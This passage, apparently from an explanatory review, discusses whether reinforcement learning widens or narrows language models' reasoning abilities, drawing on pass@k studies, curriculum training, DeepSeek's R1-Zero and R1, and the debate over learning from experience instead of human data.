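Suppose a model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raises A to 90 per cent and lowers B to zero. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 50 per cent. The trained model is more reliable on a single attempt but solves fewer different problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard problems it had answered, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of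 them. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely, while imitating a stronger model can add new ones.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the hardest problems teach so little. A common training method samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer i the advantage

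Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / spread of rewards,

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every answer is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With 16 answers per problem and a success rate of one in a thousand, this happens more than 98 per cent of the time. AlphaStar's agents had the same difficulty with long plans that they almost never completed by chance.

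Several groups have replied with cases in which reinforcement learning did expand what a model could solve. *h1* (2025) reports that a model trained on gradually longer chains of school mathematics problems beat the original even at 128 attempts per problem, while training on single problems brought no such gain. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that staged training reached a 100 per cent success rate on one family of artificial, programming-like puzzles that demand unfamiliar strategies. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports success on visual tasks for which the original model produced almost no valid solutions.

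The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves small steps the model can already do, until it can complete long solutions that it never completed before. If a problem has twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so it almost never succeeds within 256 attempts. If training raises each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the problem in 12 per cent of attempts. The complete solution is then new in any practical sense, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) likewise describes good evidence that models learn to combine old skills, and says it is unclear how far they can learn entirely new ones.

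Other 2026 results still show the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even when some of their answers earn a reward.

Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. They then had a teacher model write solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of each model's ability, trained each model to imitate those solutions, and continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the original models. A few dozen demonstrations, together with a better choice of problems, seem to have widened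 the range of problems the models could learn to solve through reinforcement learning.

The models whose sizes the studies report had at most 32 billion weights, so larger models or longer training might behave differently. Pass@k counts solved problems rather than strategies, so a model could find a new way to solve a problem it could already solve without changing its score.

Self-play avoids one of the obstacles. When a model plays a zero-sum game against an equally good copy, one side wins unless the game is drawn, so there is nearly always something to learn from. In SPIRAL, the model won between 50 and 52 per cent of games against a recent copy throughout training. Such even matches keep training going, but the attacks on KataGo show that two copies can share a blind spot.

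### R1-Zero and R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models that DeepSeek trained from the same language model, which had already learned from human text. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first giving it demonstrations of reasoning, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The developers skipped the demonstrations because they suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". R1 first imitated thousands of worked examples in a conversational style.

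R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives a lower score of 71.0 per cent for R1-Zero and 79.8 per cent for R1. R1 scored higher than R1-Zero by either figure, so the demonstrations did not hold it back on this test.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. As with the negotiating agents, the reward did not depend on whether people could follow the writing. For R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

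Comparing R1 with R1-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations, because R1 also went through a second round of imitation and further reinforcement learning. The demonstrations also weren't purely human. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that they included R1-Zero's reasoning, which people had filtered and corrected.

Both models also kept the influence of the original human text. R1-Zero's KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, so any lasting human influence came mainly through the starting weights. During training, R1-Zero began to write longer solutions, check its work and use the word "wait" when it reconsidered a step. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning the model developed by itself. However, Yue and colleagues found long solutions with similar reflection in other models before any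 reinforcement learning, so R1-Zero may have learned to use a human habit more often.

### Learning from experience instead of people

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that human data limits what AI systems can do. They reason that a system that imitates people can learn only what people already know, so they want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

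Go is the best evidence for their view, since AlphaGo Zero found corner sequences that professionals then adopted. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues in their collection of surprising AI behaviour, Silver describes self-play as millions of "micro discoveries" that build on one another. A model first trained on human text could in principle make such discoveries, just as AlphaGo found move 37 after first training on human games. The cap from human data applies only to imitation, so an agent that also learns from rewards is limited instead by which actions it tries.

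Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025 to pursue this approach, and the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. It does not appear to have published any results yet.

The main argument against giving up human data is that the agent may never earn a reward to learn from, as probably happened when AlphaStar was trained without it. StarCraft at least has a clear winner, which many tasks for language models lack. R1-Zero could start learning only because human text had already taught it to solve some of the problems.

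Researchers could test for this limit more directly by training a language model on text with every mention of one game removed. They could then train this model and an ordinary one by self-play on that game, with the same rules and amount of practice, and compare the strategies they find. The game would need to be complex enough that people haven't solved it, unlike the ones in SPIRAL.
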